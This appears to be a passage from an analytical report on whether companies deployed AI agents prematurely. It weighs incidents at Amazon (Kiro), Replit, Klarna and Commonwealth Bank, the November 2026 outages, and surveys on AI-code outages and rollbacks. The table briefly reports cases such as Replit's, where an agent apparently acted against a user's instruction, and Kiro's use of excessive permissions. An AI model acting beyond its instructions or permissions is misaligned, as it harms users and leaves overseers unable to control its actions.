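| Kiro, December 2025 | Partly, along with excessive permissions | Yes, two people normally had to approve changes | Yes, though Amazon says the access was a mistake | No, only to a general push to use AI |
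| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | Partly, in one of four incidents | Yes, an approval process and earlier incidents | Yes, one change skipped the process, and safeguards for AI were incomplete | No |
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, the user's instruction and earlier errors | Yes, nothing enforced the instruction | No |
| Klarna, 2024–2025 | Partly, according to its chief executive | Not established | Not established | Partly, since cost weighed too heavily, but no record shows an investor's demand |
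| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | No sign that it did | Yes, overtime and rising calls, according to staff | Yes, the bank admits a poor assessment | No |

The evidence for premature deployment is strongest at Replit and Amazon, where the missing precautions were inexpensive and familiar. Klarna comes closest to satisfying the fourth question. None of the five cases fully satisfies it, and neither did any of the older ones, but this time almost nobody with legal powers was investigating. The public knows about the Kiro case mainly from anonymous employees and Amazon's replies to them.

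Both sides in such disputes have reasons to slant the story. Amazon sells coding agents, so it would rather blame an engineer's permissions than the agent. Employees who fear for their jobs or dislike the tools may prefer to blame AI. The Commonwealth Bank case became clearer because the union could challenge the bank's figures before a tribunal, but even that dispute was about call volumes, not what investors had demanded.

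### The November 2026 outages

In one week of November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email service, American air traffic, several large banks and a classified government network. The organizations and officials gave much more ordinary explanations than a Fortune headline, which said that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI". The table draws on *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) and *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026).

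| Organization | Disruption | Explanation and who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email down for nearly a day, affecting 450 million users | Two bugs in network software (Microsoft) |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | More than 12,000 flights canceled | A faulty router in Arkansas (FAA) |
| United Airlines | Some pilots' applications down for 30 minutes, affecting fewer than 150 flights | A technical problem (United) |
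| National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified network down | Not a cyberattack (officials); a badly implemented patch (Senator Mark Warner's office) |
| Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase | Banking services disrupted | Badly implemented patches (Warner's office) |

None of these explanations involves an agent acting wrongly. Warner's office blamed AI indirectly, saying that AI models are finding security flaws faster than staff can safely fix them. According to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), three anonymous sources told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately given Congress the same explanation. The Next Web, which published Stanciuc's article, had not verified the Sun's report.

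The patching explanation is plausible. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, up from about 170 a year earlier. If each patch was as likely to cause an outage as before, eight times as many patches would cause about eight times as many outages. Engineers may also have had less time to test each one.

But it may not explain every outage. Microsoft said that one of its two bugs had gone undetected for three months and that the other appeared the day before the outage. Either could have arrived in a patch, but Microsoft's explanation does not establish that. Routers can also fail for reasons unrelated to security updates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the outages to patching on a much larger scale, while administration officials said the outages were not connected to one another. Both can be right if several organizations separately had trouble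 with the same growing workload.

If rushed patches were to blame, the companies were hurrying because attackers have similar AI tools, and investor pressure had little to do with it. Bank of America assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, which a bank neglecting security to satisfy shareholders would be unlikely to do.

The patches may also have been worth the outages. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. Amit Shah, another executive Forlini interviewed, called the outages "a failure of implementation", because the person who approves a patch may not see which other systems it affects. To judge who is right about a particular patch, one would need to know how likely an attack was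 and how much damage more testing would have prevented.

A careful list of agent failures in November would leave out the outages unless someone shows that an agent made the change that caused one.

### Surveys of outages from AI-written code

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey by Undo in which 81% of engineering leaders said their organization had suffered a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo surveyed 300 senior leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. It sells debugging tools, so it benefits if companies worry about bugs.

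Undo also chose companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases, where faults are most likely to cause trouble. "Linked to" could cover anything from code an agent wrote and deployed alone to a bad suggestion an engineer accepted.

A high percentage of companies can also have an incident when the error rate is very low. Suppose each company shipped 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months. If one change in 600 caused an incident, 81% of the companies would have at least one. Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written changes a week, or about 34,000 in six months. If every company shipped that many, one harmful change in 20,000 would produce the same 81%. The percentage alone therefore can't show how careful the companies were.

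To judge AI's effect, researchers would need to compare the number of changes and the number and severity of incidents for AI-generated code with the same figures for code that people wrote. Undo's respondents said that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it. This comes closer to measuring premature deployment, but engineers do not fully understand all of their colleagues' code either, and the survey would need a comparable figure for that code. In the same survey, 79% of leaders saw no faster release cycles than before AI, so if AI is making these companies rush, most of them are not releasing software any sooner as a result.

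Surveys report very different rates of reversal. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reported that 74% of enterprises in a global survey had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after deployment. *AI Rollback* (2026) reported that 18% of organizations in a survey by CambrianEdge.ai had abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives because of quality failures and adoption problems.

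The two figures may both be accurate. A large company counts toward the 74% if it withdraws a single agent for any reason, while the lower figure covers organizations more generally and counts only withdrawals for particular reasons. Neither survey shows what share of agents failed. CambrianEdge.ai also found that 62% of organizations had no defined process for reviewing AI-generated work. That may be more worrying than either figure, because these organizations could have many undetected errors, and so no reason yet to reverse a deployment.

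### The deployments nobody hears about

Nobody knows how many agents were doing similar work when the failures reported in the news happened, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. If companies deployed twice as many agents this year as last, they could expect twice as many failures even if they were just as careful.

When an early deployment succeeds, the news rarely reports that it was early. Suppose an insurer requires its claims agent to score 98% on a test, launches it at 94%, and finds that it does better than the adjusters. The insurer may announce the launch and the savings, but it has no reason to mention that it ignored its own standard. If the agent had failed, a leaked email about the test would have been newsworthy.

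Some early launches also fail without anyone outside the company knowing. A company that withdraws an agent before customers complain can call the change an upgrade. The known cases are more likely to involve famous companies, visible outages, angry employees or a chief executive who talks freely.

### When a reversal is good news

Companies also withdraw agents for reasons unrelated to failure. In ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about*, Gartner analyst Anushree Verma attributes many stalled projects to unclear value, rising costs and inadequate controls. The article describes the result as pruning rather than abandonment. If a company set a rule for stopping a trial and then followed it, a survey would count that as a reversal. That company might be better managed than one that has never withdrawn an agent because it has never checked one.

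How quickly a company reverses matters more than the fact that it reverses. Commonwealth Bank took weeks to admit its mistake, while Klarna took more than a year. The bank was quick partly because the union pressured it, but also because it still had the 45 employees. It could take them off the redundancy list, which is much easier than finding and training replacements.

*The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Ford spent years handing vehicle quality checks to automated systems and let experienced engineers go. In June 2026, it put 350 experienced engineers, some of them former employees, back on quality. A Ford vice president said the company had mistakenly thought AI and its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. These systems may not have been agents, but the example shows how a company can lose expertise before anyone knows whether the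 technology can replace it.

A reversal does not undo the harm already done. Sullivan and her colleagues still spent weeks expecting to lose their jobs, and an insurer that brings back its adjusters would still have to find the families whose claims its agent wrongly refused months earlier.

To make a reversal easier, our insurer could wait three months after the agent takes over before letting go of the 50 adjusters it plans to replace. Keeping them would cost about $1.3 million at $50 an hour. Meanwhile, they could reopen a sample of the claims the agent refused, and they would be available if the insurer had to stop using the agent.
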